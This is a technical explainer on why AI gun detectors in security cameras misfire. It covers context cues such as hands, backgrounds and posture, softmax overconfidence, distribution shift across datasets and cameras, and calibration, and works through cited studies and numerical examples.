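
The first layer of VGG-16 has a patch 3 pixels wide, and the second widens it to 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. The same formula applies to pooling, with *k* = 2. Each pooling step doubles *j*, so the patch grows faster as the network gets deeper. The table converts the widths into distances in the scene for the camera in the earlier example, which records 96 pixels per metre at 10 metres, or 32 after the software shrinks the frame.

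| Block of layers in VGG-16 | Patch width | Width in scene, full frame | Width in scene, shrunken frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 pixels | 5 cm | 16 cm |
| 2 | 14 pixels | 15 cm | 44 cm |
| 3 | 40 pixels | 42 cm | 1.3 m |
| 4 | 92 pixels | 96 cm | 2.9 m |
| 5 | 196 pixels | 2.0 m | 6.1 m |

In the full frame, a value in the network's last block centred on a 19-pixel pistol depends on a patch two metres wide, which contains the person's arms and torso and part of the wall. The pistol fills about 0.6 per cent of that patch. Pixels near the centre usually have more influence than those near the edge, because more routes lead from them to that value. With two successive filters of width three, for example, the middle pixel has three routes and each outermost pixel has one.

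An object's surroundings can affect how it is classified even after a detector draws a box around it. Faster R-CNN classifies each box using feature-map values that also depend on pixels outside the box. A second classifier that examines a crop of the original picture, as in the system of Qi and colleagues, is not affected by a distant wall outside the crop, but a crop tight enough to exclude the wall still contains the fingers around the grip.

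### How a hand can push a phone over the threshold

The final layer adds up evidence, so a strong cue from the hand can make up for a weak one from the object. Suppose a detector computes the lead of "pistol" over "background" as

$$s = -3 + \text{object} + \text{hand} + \text{arm}$$

and converts it into a score with the two-label formula, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A phone gives 1 point of object evidence and a pistol 4. A closed hand adds 2 points and an outstretched arm 1.5. For simplicity, a missing cue adds nothing.

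| Scene | Object | Hand | Arm | Lead | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone on a table | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Phone in a closed hand | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Phone in a closed hand, arm outstretched | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Pistol on a table | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Pistol in a closed hand, arm outstretched | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.8, this detector mistakes the phone in the outstretched hand for a gun and misses the pistol on the table. A real network combines cues in more complicated ways before the final sum, but a strong cue can still make up for a weak one.

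The weight on the hand need not be a mistake. By Bayes' rule, a closed hand changes the odds of a gun as follows:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{gun}\mid\text{hand})}{P(\text{no gun}\mid\text{hand})} = \ln\frac{P(\text{gun})}{P(\text{no gun})} + \ln\frac{P(\text{hand}\mid\text{gun})}{P(\text{hand}\mid\text{no gun})}$$

If 90 per cent of the gun pictures in a training set show a closed hand and only 12 per cent of the others do, the last term is ln 7.5, or about 2. (The absence of a closed hand should also count against a gun, but the table leaves this out.) In a school corridor, people often hold things. If 60 per cent of the harmless crops there show a closed hand, the term should be ln 1.5, or about 0.4. The detector therefore gives the hand about five times as much weight as it should in the corridor. With the lower weight, the phone in the outstretched hand would score 0.48, well below the threshold.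 Adding pictures of hands holding harmless objects to the training set lowers the weight in this way.

### White backgrounds in the pistol pictures

The same arithmetic applies to the white backgrounds that Olmos and colleagues blamed for most of their second classifier's 11 false positives. A white background helps to identify pistols only if it is more common in training pictures with pistols than in those without, so its presence in most of the training pictures doesn't fully explain the error. If 80 per cent of the pistol pictures and 40 per cent of the others had white backgrounds, a white background would add ln 2, or about 0.7, to the lead; if the shares were equal, it would add nothing. The paper does not give the shares, but the team's first collection drew partly on gun catalogues, which often show their goods on white. The obvious check would be to replace the white in the false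 positives with grey and see whether the pistol score falls, but the paper does not report doing this.

A detector is less likely than an image classifier to learn to treat a white background as a sign of a pistol. Faster R-CNN learns from many boxes in each picture, and a box containing only white wall counts as background even when a pistol appears elsewhere. The gripping hand is a harder problem because it lies partly or wholly inside the box labelled "pistol".

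### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues tested the influence of backgrounds directly, though not with guns. They cut objects from nine broad classes, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments, out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one version the new background came from another picture of the same class, and in the other it came from a picture of a randomly chosen class. Both versions have rough edges from the cutting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background. The table gives accuracy for two ResNet-50 networks.

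| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Gap between the last two | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The network trained on all of ImageNet lost 14 points of accuracy when objects were cut out and pasted onto a suitable background, more than twice as much as it lost when that background was replaced with a random one. Comparing the random-background pictures directly with the originals would have made both losses look like effects of the background.

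Networks trained on only nine broad classes relied more on backgrounds. Their gaps ranged from 13 to 22 points across the designs tested, against 6 to 14 for networks trained on ImageNet. The number of labels seems to explain little of this difference. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks on the same pictures with 144 labels instead of nine, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points. More training pictures hardly changed it either, and Xiao and colleagues could not explain most of the difference. Gun detectors often have only one or two labels, but these results suggest that this alone may not make them rely much more on backgrounds.

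Lower accuracy means that the network gave the right label less often, but a false gun report also requires it to choose the label "gun". The closest parallel in the study is a test with deliberately misleading backgrounds. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made the network give the background's label instead of the object's. A single background from an insect picture did this for 52 per cent of the objects that weren't insects. These are worst cases, and few of the ordinary backgrounds caused errors by themselves. More often the background helped, and the network needed it to classify about 35 per cent of the test pictures correctly.

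Training on randomly swapped backgrounds reduced the problem. It raised accuracy on pictures with random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy somewhat on the originals. Developers could similarly paste pistols and phones onto the same set of corridors. Separating a pistol from a hand would be harder, because a cut-out of a held pistol either includes the fingers or has gaps where they covered it. Pérez-Hernández and colleagues avoided that difficulty by photographing different objects in similar grips.

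### Animals in front of new cameras

Moving a system to a new place changes the background naturally, unlike artificial background swaps. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied this with camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when an animal triggers them. They trained a classifier on 13,553 pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on new pictures from those sites and from nine others in the same region with a similar mix of species.

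| Test | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Crop around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping cut errors by at least half in both places, but the classifier still made more than twice as many at new sites. The strip of background left in the crop may explain some of that difference. Lighting, viewing angle and type of camera also varied between sites, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the background as the swapped pictures do. Beery and colleagues also report that a commercial service identified a cow in a pasture with 0.99 confidence but left "cow" out of its top five labels for two pictures of cows by the sea.

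A school that installs a gun detector is a new site in this sense, with its own walls, lamps and camera angles. The figures suggest that testing the detector on footage from the cameras used in training would overstate how well it would work there. They do not predict how many false gun reports the school would get, because the table counts confusion between species, not animals reported in empty scenes.

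### Do newer models still depend on context?

Newer networks make fewer mistakes overall, but their accuracy still falls when an object appears in an unlikely place. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 models, including CNNs, vision transformers and CLIP, on more than 950,000 pictures of objects pasted onto new backgrounds.

They also put a number on how badly each object fitted its background. Each label has a set of weights in a network's final layer, written here as a vector *u*. For two labels *i* and *j*, the distance is

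$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

averaged over ten networks after rescaling. It is small when the same features raise the scores of both labels. By this measure, "holster" lies close to several weapons, which is no surprise, as photographs often show them together. It means that features which raise the "holster" score tend to raise weapon scores too, so a dark pouch on a belt might add a little to a gun score. The study did not test that.

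Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points, depending on the model, from the smallest to the largest distance between the object and the background's original label. The average drop was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after Bersch and colleagues adjusted for object size and position and for some objects and backgrounds being harder than others. CLIP showed the same decline, so learning from captions does not remove the dependence on context.

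After the object was removed and the hole filled in, six representative models still identified it from the background alone 13.3 per cent of the time on average. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 labels closest to the right one, so a background can suggest a family of related objects.

Natural scenes, such as forests and seas, caused most of the average decline. In scenes with people or buildings, accuracy more often rose as the object became less typical of the setting. The researchers suggest that indoor and urban scenes are more varied and therefore create weaker expectations. If so, a school corridor may mislead a network less than a forest does, and the 14.5-point figure would be a poor guide to gun detection by security cameras.

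They also looked inside several vision transformers. In some errors, many patches of the picture supported the correct label, but the model still gave a wrong one. For one model, the researchers switched to the second-ranked label when its score was close to the top label's and its supporting patches formed a tighter cluster. This corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. They tuned the rule on the same pictures, so it would probably do less well on new ones. The result still suggests that context can override evidence about the object, even when the network has extracted enough of it.

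*WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports a much larger drop. A version of CLIP adapted to African camera-trap pictures was right 84.77 per cent of the time on African pictures but 16.17 per cent on American ones. Much of that drop may have little to do with backgrounds, because the two continents also have different animals.

### A thermometer in a dark-skinned hand

In spring 2020, many countries began to check travellers' temperatures with infrared thermometers, which often have a pistol grip. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated systems, gave photographs of the thermometers to Google's image-labelling service. Its article *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports that the service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" to a similar picture of a light-skinned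 person.

The first comparison used different photographs, so the angle or lighting could have caused the difference. The second, on 3 April, was better controlled. It used one photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, which the service labelled "gun", and a copy with a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand, which it labelled "monocular". AlgorithmWatch's later article *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* gives the second label as "tool". The service can return several labels for one picture, which may explain the discrepancy.

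By 6 April, the service no longer returned "gun" for the picture. Tracy Frey, a director at Google, called the original result "unacceptable" and apologised. She told AlgorithmWatch that Google had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and had seen no evidence of systemic bias, but her quoted statement includes no figures. Google adjusted the confidence scores, and according to the later article, the service now shows "gun" only when its confidence is very high. Like raising a threshold, this makes false reports rarer for everyone, but by itself it does not change how much the hand contributes to the score.

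The overlay test shows that the hand's pixels affected the label, since the thermometer, grip and background stayed the same. It does not show that skin colour was the reason. The overlay also changed the contrast between the hand and the thermometer and may have hidden details of the skin, and its salmon colour does not closely resemble a natural skin tone. If "gun" scored only slightly higher than "monocular", a small change of almost any kind could have reversed their order.

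Nor can one photograph show how often such errors happen. To find out, researchers could photograph many objects in both dark-skinned and light-skinned hands, under the same conditions, and count the pairs in which only one picture gets the label "gun". If skin colour makes no difference, each of these pairs is like a coin toss, and the chance that all *n* of them go against the dark-skinned hand is

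$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

The probability is 50 per cent for one pair and about one in a thousand for ten. The figure for ten holds only if the pairs were not chosen for their striking results, which are the ones people share online. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, tried several images and thought the case might be "a case of inaccuracy without a statistical bias".

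AlgorithmWatch suggests that dark-skinned people probably appeared more often in violent scenes in the training pictures. This is plausible, and it would produce the effect in the same way as the white backgrounds. But the article has no data on Google's training pictures, so the explanation is untested. Google's denial of systemic bias is equally hard to check without its figures.

The thermometer's shape and the way people hold it could be enough to cause the error, even if skin colour has no effect. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance*, an unrelated detector also mistook a held infrared thermometer for a firearm, and did the same with a held phone. It was trained on only 400 images, drawn from a set of 500 that included just 50 harmless examples.

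### Giving the detector a skeleton

Some researchers deliberately give gun detectors information about posture. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues built their detector around OpenPose, a program that locates 25 points on each person's body, such as the neck, elbows and wrists. The system uses the elbow and wrist to estimate each hand's position, then crops the image around it. One network checks the crop for a handgun.

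A second network examines a simple white-on-black drawing of the person's skeleton. To make people of different sizes and at different distances comparable, the system measures every point from the neck and divides by the distance from the neck to the lower spine:

$$k_n = \frac{j_n - j_0}{\lVert j_1 - j_0 \rVert}$$

Here *j*₀ is the neck, *j*₁ the lower spine and *j*ₙ any other point. The researchers then cut the drawing in half and use the side that contains the hand. Otherwise, a person with a pistol in one hand would produce the same skeleton for both hands, labelled "handgun" for one and "no handgun" for the other, and the network would learn little from it.

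The system joins the outputs of the two networks into one list of numbers, from which it calculates the answer. If *h* stands for the numbers from the hand and *q* for those from the skeleton, a final layer of the usual kind gives

$$s = b + v_h \cdot h + v_q \cdot q$$

which is the simple additive score again, with posture as a separate term.

The researchers measured what posture adds by comparing this system with a version that uses only the hand crops. They tested on the original and darkened YouTube frames from their lighting test, with 297 handguns, on half-size copies, and on 300 pictures from the Monash collection, with 300 handguns. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5.

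| Test pictures | Missed guns, hand only | Missed guns, with posture | False positives, hand only | False positives, with posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 78 | 48 | 6 | 22 |
| YouTube, darkened | 101 | 70 | 5 | 27 |
| YouTube, half size | 72 | 37 | 8 | 25 |
| Monash | 239 | 199 | 2 | 11 |

Using posture reduced missed guns but increased false positives in every test. On the original YouTube frames, the system found 30 more guns and produced 16 more false positives. That looks like a reasonable trade-off when almost every picture contains a gun, but in a building where guns almost never appear, posture would help find almost no additional guns.

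Using posture made the system more likely to report guns, but also better at telling them from other objects. Average precision, which takes all thresholds into account, rose from 79.1 to 83.9 on the original frames and from 24.7 to 34.7 on the Monash pictures. A higher threshold might therefore remove some of the extra false positives and keep part of the gain.

The version without the skeleton network still uses OpenPose to find the hands, and it made 6 false positives on the YouTube frames, compared with about 46 for YOLOv3. It looks only at hands, so it cannot make mistakes elsewhere in the picture, and its training included many hands without guns. Knowing where the hands are therefore seems to reduce false positives, while treating the whole posture as evidence seems to increase them. Because the system looks only at hands, it also cannot report a pistol on a table or in a holster.

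### When posture helps and when it misleads

Posture is most useful when the gun is barely visible. At 10 metres, a person 1.7 metres tall spans about 163 pixels from head to foot in the example camera's image, while the pistol spans 19. A program can still find the elbows and wrists when the trigger guard is no longer visible. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues show two guns, one blurred and the other almost completely hidden, that only the version using posture found. In both pictures, the person was clearly in a shooting stance.

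They also show the opposite case, in which a person's posture and the object in their right hand led to a false report. The version without posture classified every hand in that picture correctly. The benefit and the error have the same cause. If a distant phone and a distant pistol look alike, a shooting stance raises the gun score of both by the same amount. Posture then helps tell them apart only to the extent that people with guns adopt the stance more often than people without.

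How often a harmless pose counts as evidence of a gun depends on the place. The system learned from images of shooting practice, a man posing with a handgun in a room and a video game character in shooting animations, where an outstretched arm nearly always goes with a gun. At a school, pupils also hold out their arms to take photographs with their phones, and the flagged clarinet and the student's hand position at Kenwood suggest other harmless poses that could count as evidence. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues left everyday objects such as phones and wallets to future work, so their figures do not measure how often this would happen.

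Posture can also help a detector rule out a gun. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* shows a student with a book that a detector mistook for a gun until it was given information about his posture. The example is believable because people seldom hold a book as they would a pistol, but it is a single picture, and the comparison gives no error rate.

*Automatic Handgun Detection with Deep Learning in Video Surveillance Images* (2021) describes another way to combine posture and appearance, which is to draw the skeletons on the pictures before running a detector on them. In the comparison by Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues, this method made about 15 false reports on the YouTube frames and missed 81 guns, slightly more of each than looking at hands alone.

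The same comparison includes a method by Basit and colleagues that uses the person only to reject gun detections. It detects people and guns separately, pairs them up and uses a network to classify whether the person is carrying the gun. It made about 23 false reports, half as many as YOLOv3, but missed 162 guns, compared with 120 for YOLOv3. Because the method acts only on objects that the detector has already reported, a shooting stance alone cannot cause it to report a gun, but it also cannot recover the blurred and hidden guns for which posture is most useful.

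## Confident answers to unfamiliar images

A classifier can give a gun score near 1 to an object it has never learned to name, partly because the softmax formula divides a total of 1 among the labels on the model's list. A closed hand or a tube end can raise the gun score of a harmless object, but these cues alone do not explain a score that high.

### Dividing the full score among known labels

Suppose a classifier has only the labels revolver, hair dryer and drill, and the picture shows a plastic ray gun. If the raw scores are 4, 2 and 1, then

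$$p_{\text{revolver}} = \frac{e^4}{e^4+e^2+e^1} = \frac{54.6}{54.6+7.4+2.7} \approx 0.84$$

The classifier gives "revolver" 0.84, "hair dryer" 0.11 and "drill" 0.04. None of these labels is right, so no way of dividing the total among them could be right. The 0.84 is only the estimated probability of a revolver if the object must be one of these three things. Even with no evidence for any label, the classifier would have to give each one 0.33, because the scores must add up to 1.

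If the developers add the label "toy gun" and the network gives it a raw score of 5, the sum rises to 213.1. The probability of "revolver" then falls from 84 to 26 per cent, although the evidence for a revolver has not changed, because the probability depends on the list of labels as well as the picture.

Many recent models compare a picture with written label names, so a developer can add "toy gun" without retraining. But they often still use softmax to divide the total probability among the listed labels. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes one test that does this with the names of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Adding labels helps only with objects that somebody thought to include.

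Some detectors, including YOLOv3, calculate 1/(1 + e^(−s)) separately for each label, where s is the label's raw score. The results don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they can all be low at once. But this doesn't correct a raw score that is too high. A raw score of 4 for "revolver" still becomes 0.98, whatever the other labels get.

### What a "background" label changes

A detector such as Faster R-CNN has a "background" label, so it can give a toy a low score for every weapon. Adding "background" to the three original labels with a raw score of 5 lowers "revolver" to 0.26, just as adding "toy gun" did. With a raw score of 2, "revolver" only drops to 0.76. The label therefore helps if the network has learned to give that kind of object a high background score.

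The "background" label has its own weights, which training adjusts to fit the gun-free regions in the collection. Nothing in the training formula defines the label as "everything else". With only two labels, the "pistol" score minus the "background" score is a weighted sum of the object's features plus a constant. The points where this difference is zero form a flat boundary through the space of possible features, and every object falls on one side or the other, however little it resembles the training pictures. If the training pictures include no clarinets, the side a clarinet falls on depends on which features it shares with the pistols and which it shares with the walls, phones and dogs.

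Training on more gun-free pictures helps a classifier draw a more accurate boundary between guns and other objects, but the pictures cannot cover every object. The deepest classifier from Qi and colleagues still labelled some harmless objects as guns after training on 94,000 gun-free pictures.

### How confidence can grow far from the training pictures

Because the boundary is flat, moving an object's features further into the pistol side increases the lead, and the score with it, even if there are no training pictures in that direction. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that these networks almost always make high-confidence predictions on inputs far enough from their training data.

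Their proof treats each ReLU in the network as a switch. For any one picture, some of the switches are on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network reduces to one simple formula for each label:

$$f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

Here *x* is the list of pixel values, *v* is a list of weights and *a* is a constant. Changing the picture enough flips some of the switches, which changes *v* and *a*. The network is therefore piecewise linear, so the space of all possible inputs divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own formula. This is also true with max pooling, because choosing the largest of four values is another kind of switch.

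Next, multiply every pixel value by a factor *α*. As *α* grows, the input moves along a straight line away from zero. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it, so the moving input cannot leave a region and later return. Because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and stay there. In that last region, the lead of label *k* over label *l* is

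$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$$

The constants do not grow, but the other term grows in proportion to *α*. If label *k* has the largest value of *v* · *x*, its lead over every other label increases without limit, and its softmax score approaches 1:

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{-[\alpha (v_k-v_l)\cdot x + (a_k-a_l)]}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1$$

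The argument holds only if a single label scores highest, so no two labels may have identical weights in that region, and *x* must not be one of the rare inputs that produce a tie. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network having identical weights for two labels.

For two labels with equal constants, an input that is already in its last region behaves like this:

| Scaling factor | Lead in raw score | Confidence score |
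|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.999999998 |

Scaling the input adds no evidence about the object. The theorem does not determine which label gets the highest score, and in a gun detector it could just as well be "background".

Softmax alone does not produce this behaviour. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which calculate each raw score from the input's distance to every training picture. Each picture contributes less the farther it is from the input, so when an input is far from all of them, the raw scores become nearly equal and softmax gives each of *K* labels about 1/*K*. They say that guaranteeing the same result for neural networks is an important open problem.

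### Bounded pixels and nearby lookalikes

A camera cannot produce most of the inputs in the proof. A barrel pixel with a value of 40 would reach 400 when multiplied by ten, but pixel values stop at 255. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason, but they still tested what happens in practice.

Researchers scaled up pictures of random noise until the network's top score reached 99.9 per cent. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the median scaling factor was 8.1. Limiting pixel values removes the mathematical guarantee of a confident answer, but when the researchers cut every value back to the permitted range, the network still gave 99.9 per cent of the pictures a top score above 95 per cent. Scaling by 8.1 pushes about 88 per cent of random values past the limit, so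 a typical picture must have been mostly white with coloured specks.

A picture of a toy pistol scores highly as a gun because it shares features with pictures of real pistols. It lies close to those pictures, so a theorem about inputs far from all the training data does not explain its score. A picture of a crisp packet or a clarinet resembles the gun pictures less, but it is still much closer to them than a picture of white specks is, because the object appears in the same sort of hand, in front of the same sort of wall. The theorem shows that a high score does not prove that an image resembles the training data, but it is a poor explanation of any particular school alarm.

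### New photographs and new viewpoints

Researchers call images out of distribution if they are unlike the ones a model was trained on, but even small differences can cause errors. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set for ImageNet, following the original process as closely as they could. They took Flickr photographs from around the same time as the originals and had workers check them under the original instructions. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new pictures, now known as ImageNetV2, than on the original test set.

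One suspicion was that a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the old test pictures. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and the better models lost slightly less:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

with both accuracies in per cent. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they could almost restore the old accuracies by keeping only the easiest candidates. A small difference in how people select pictures was worth about five years of progress at the time.

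Barbu, Mayo and colleagues deliberately made the differences larger in *ObjectNet*. They asked people to photograph objects in their own homes, following random instructions about the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint. The resulting test set has 50,000 pictures and 313 labels, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On the shared labels, the leading networks of 2012 to 2018 performed 40 to 45 per cent worse than on ImageNet. The published comparison does not separate the effects of viewpoint, rotation and background, all of which would change if a detector moved from catalogue photographs to a corridor.

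Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested the effects of position and rotation alone, using 3D models of 30 objects, such as school buses and traffic lights, on a plain background. The network Inception-v3 labelled 83 per cent of the pictures correctly from ordinary viewpoints. When the researchers placed and turned the objects at random, median accuracy fell to 3.09 per cent. The wrong answers included 990 of the 1,000 possible labels.

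The 3 per cent figure overstates the effect of rotation, because random placement also left many objects small and far from the camera, and correct answers were concentrated among the closer ones. The typical score was 0.21 for a wrong label and 0.41 for a right one, so a score threshold would have removed many of the errors. But the errors with scores of 0.7 or more still involved 797 different labels and occurred in all kinds of poses.

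### Where recent models stand

These gaps are much smaller in newer networks. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several large networks by freezing them and training only a final layer on ImageNet. The table lists four of them alongside four older networks from the study by Recht and colleagues.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
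| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet-5 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 7.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 7.5 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 7.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 7.0 |

The old formula would predict 77.9 per cent for DINOv3 on the new pictures, 3.5 points below its actual result. Accuracy has improved even more on ObjectNet, where DINOv2 scored 66.4 per cent, SigLIP 2 78.6, DINOv3 79.0 and PEcore 80.2. The best networks now do only 9 or 10 points worse there than on ImageNet. They also trained on far more pictures and received larger images than the networks of 2018, so the comparison does not show which change helped. Accuracy on ImageNet has barely changed. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) claims a record of 89.3 per cent, which PEcore had already reached in the DINOv3 comparison.

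Detectors have improved too. One built on DINOv3 had an average precision of 65.6 on COCO's everyday photographs and 66.4 on COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of objects under six kinds of changed conditions. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the changed conditions may still make detection harder, but the scores don't show the collapse that older tests suggest.

Unusual poses remained difficult for longer. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models 51 rendered objects, both upright and turned, and asked them to choose between the right label and a wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. With unlimited time, people were right about 98.9 per cent of the turned objects, while the best of five vision networks scored 70.1 per cent. Accuracy also dropped sharply on turned objects for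 GPT-4, Claude and SigLIP models, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 per cent.

The researchers chose many of the poses because they had fooled another network, EfficientNet, and this choice put networks at a disadvantage. On the turned objects that EfficientNet had recognised, the best vision network was right 82 per cent of the time, and people were almost always right. In earlier work by two of the researchers, EfficientNet failed on only 14.5 per cent of random poses. Alcorn and colleagues found a failure rate of 97 per cent, but they used a weaker network and many distant objects.

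Later tests measured related skills. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well models mark out objects seen from extreme viewpoints. SigLIP 2's performance dropped substantially, while DINOv3 and CLIP held up better. *Every9D-22M* (2026) found that the best existing general model estimated an object's orientation to within 30 degrees less than half the time. It also noted that the viewpoints in ImageNet3D, a collection of ImageNet photographs with orientations added, are heavily concentrated around the object's own height. Security cameras usually look down from a ceiling, so photographs like these would give a gun detector few training examples from that angle.

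The newest general-purpose models are still less accurate on unfamiliar material. *AdaLoop* (2026) tests them on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws and folded shapes. GPT-6 Astra fell from 92.6 per cent on familiar versions to 80.6 on unfamiliar ones, Gemini 4 Argon from 87.6 to 73.0, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3 to 48.7. Solving these puzzles is different from identifying everyday objects, and none of the tests measures how often a model mistakes something for a gun.

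### From acted scenes to real crime footage

The CCTV-Gun benchmark by Yellapragada and colleagues is the most relevant test of how gun detectors handle a change in images. Its three collections of security camera pictures differ in the size of the guns and in other ways.

| Collection | Pictures | With a handgun | Different backgrounds | Picture size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monash (acted scenes) | 2,857 | 2,852 | 41 | 512 × 512 |
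| Seville (mock attack) | 3,294 | 1,115 | 3 | 1,920 × 1,080 |
| UCF-Crime (real robberies and shootings) | 1,616 | 1,597 | 76 | 320 × 240 |

All five detectors started with weights learned from COCO. In the standard test ("same" in the table), the researchers trained each detector on most of one collection and tested it on the rest. In the cross-dataset test ("other"), they trained it on two collections and tested it on all of the third. The table gives the average precision for handguns, counting a detection as correct if it overlapped the real gun by at least 50 per cent.

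| Detector | Monash, same | Monash, other | Seville, same | Seville, other | UCF-Crime, same | UCF-Crime, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | 86.8 | 47.8 | 43.7 | 22.1 | 43.4 | 3.7 |
| Deformable DETR | 89.3 | 61.2 | 36.5 | 15.9 | 48.4 | 11.7 |
| DetectoRS | 87.4 | 60.7 | 48.9 | 25.7 | 54.5 | 10.3 |
| Faster R-CNN with Swin-T | 91.7 | 48.5 | 44.8 | 26.2 | 57.4 | 6.8 |
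| Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T | 88.2 | 47.9 | 48.1 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 7.7 |

Detectors trained only on acted scenes were nearly useless on footage of real crimes. Yellapragada and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the clear, high-resolution acted scenes and the low-resolution real footage. Average precision for people in the crime footage was between 16.0 and 64.4 after training on the acted scenes, compared with 86.5 to 89.5 after training on the crime footage itself. This supports their explanation, because the small size of handguns cannot be the whole problem if the detectors were also worse at detecting people.

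The detectors' ranking also changed, unlike in the ImageNet experiment. Swin-T did best on Monash pictures after training on that collection, but Deformable DETR beat it by almost 13 points when both had trained on the other two collections. A buyer who chose a detector by its results on the developer's own footage could easily pick the wrong one.

Some of the drop may occur because the standard test is unusually easy. The Seville collection has only three backgrounds, so the training and test pictures must share them. The two tests also use different pictures, since one covers a small part of a collection and the other covers all of it.

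Further training on crime footage recovered most of the loss. Detectors that had first trained on the acted scenes then scored between 32.2 and 56.7 on real crimes. Those trained on COCO and then directly on crime footage did at least as well, at 43.4 to 57.4. Training on acted scenes first gave no benefit there, and training on footage like that of the intended cameras mattered much more.

The benchmark does not test how a detector trained only on web pictures of guns performs on security footage. Yellapragada and colleagues removed 4,954 stock photographs from the Monash collection because they did not look like security footage. The results also do not count false reports. Only 19 of the crime pictures contain no handgun, so a score of 3.7 could reflect missed guns, false detections elsewhere in the frame, or both.

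### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Of all the pictures with a score near 0.8, about 80 per cent should have the correct label. A common measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts *N* test pictures into groups by score and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

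where group *b* contains *n* pictures. Suppose 100 pictures have an average score of 0.9 but only 70 correct labels, while 300 have an average of 0.6 and 180 correct labels. The mismatches are 0.2 and 0, so the error is a quarter of 0.2, or 0.05.

The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number *T* before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

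Developers choose *T* so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled pictures. With *T* = 2, the ray gun's raw scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and "revolver" drops from 0.84 to 0.63. "Revolver" is still the top label because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

For a detector with two labels, temperature scaling cannot improve the choice of alerts, because it doesn't change how objects rank. A phone that scored above a pistol before scaling still does afterward. A gun score of 0.8 means that the raw score for "gun" is 1.39 higher than the raw score for the other label. With *T* = 2, the same difference gives a score of 0.67, so a threshold of 0.67 after scaling reports exactly the same objects as a threshold of 0.8 did before. The scaled scores may still better reflect how likely each alert is to be correct.

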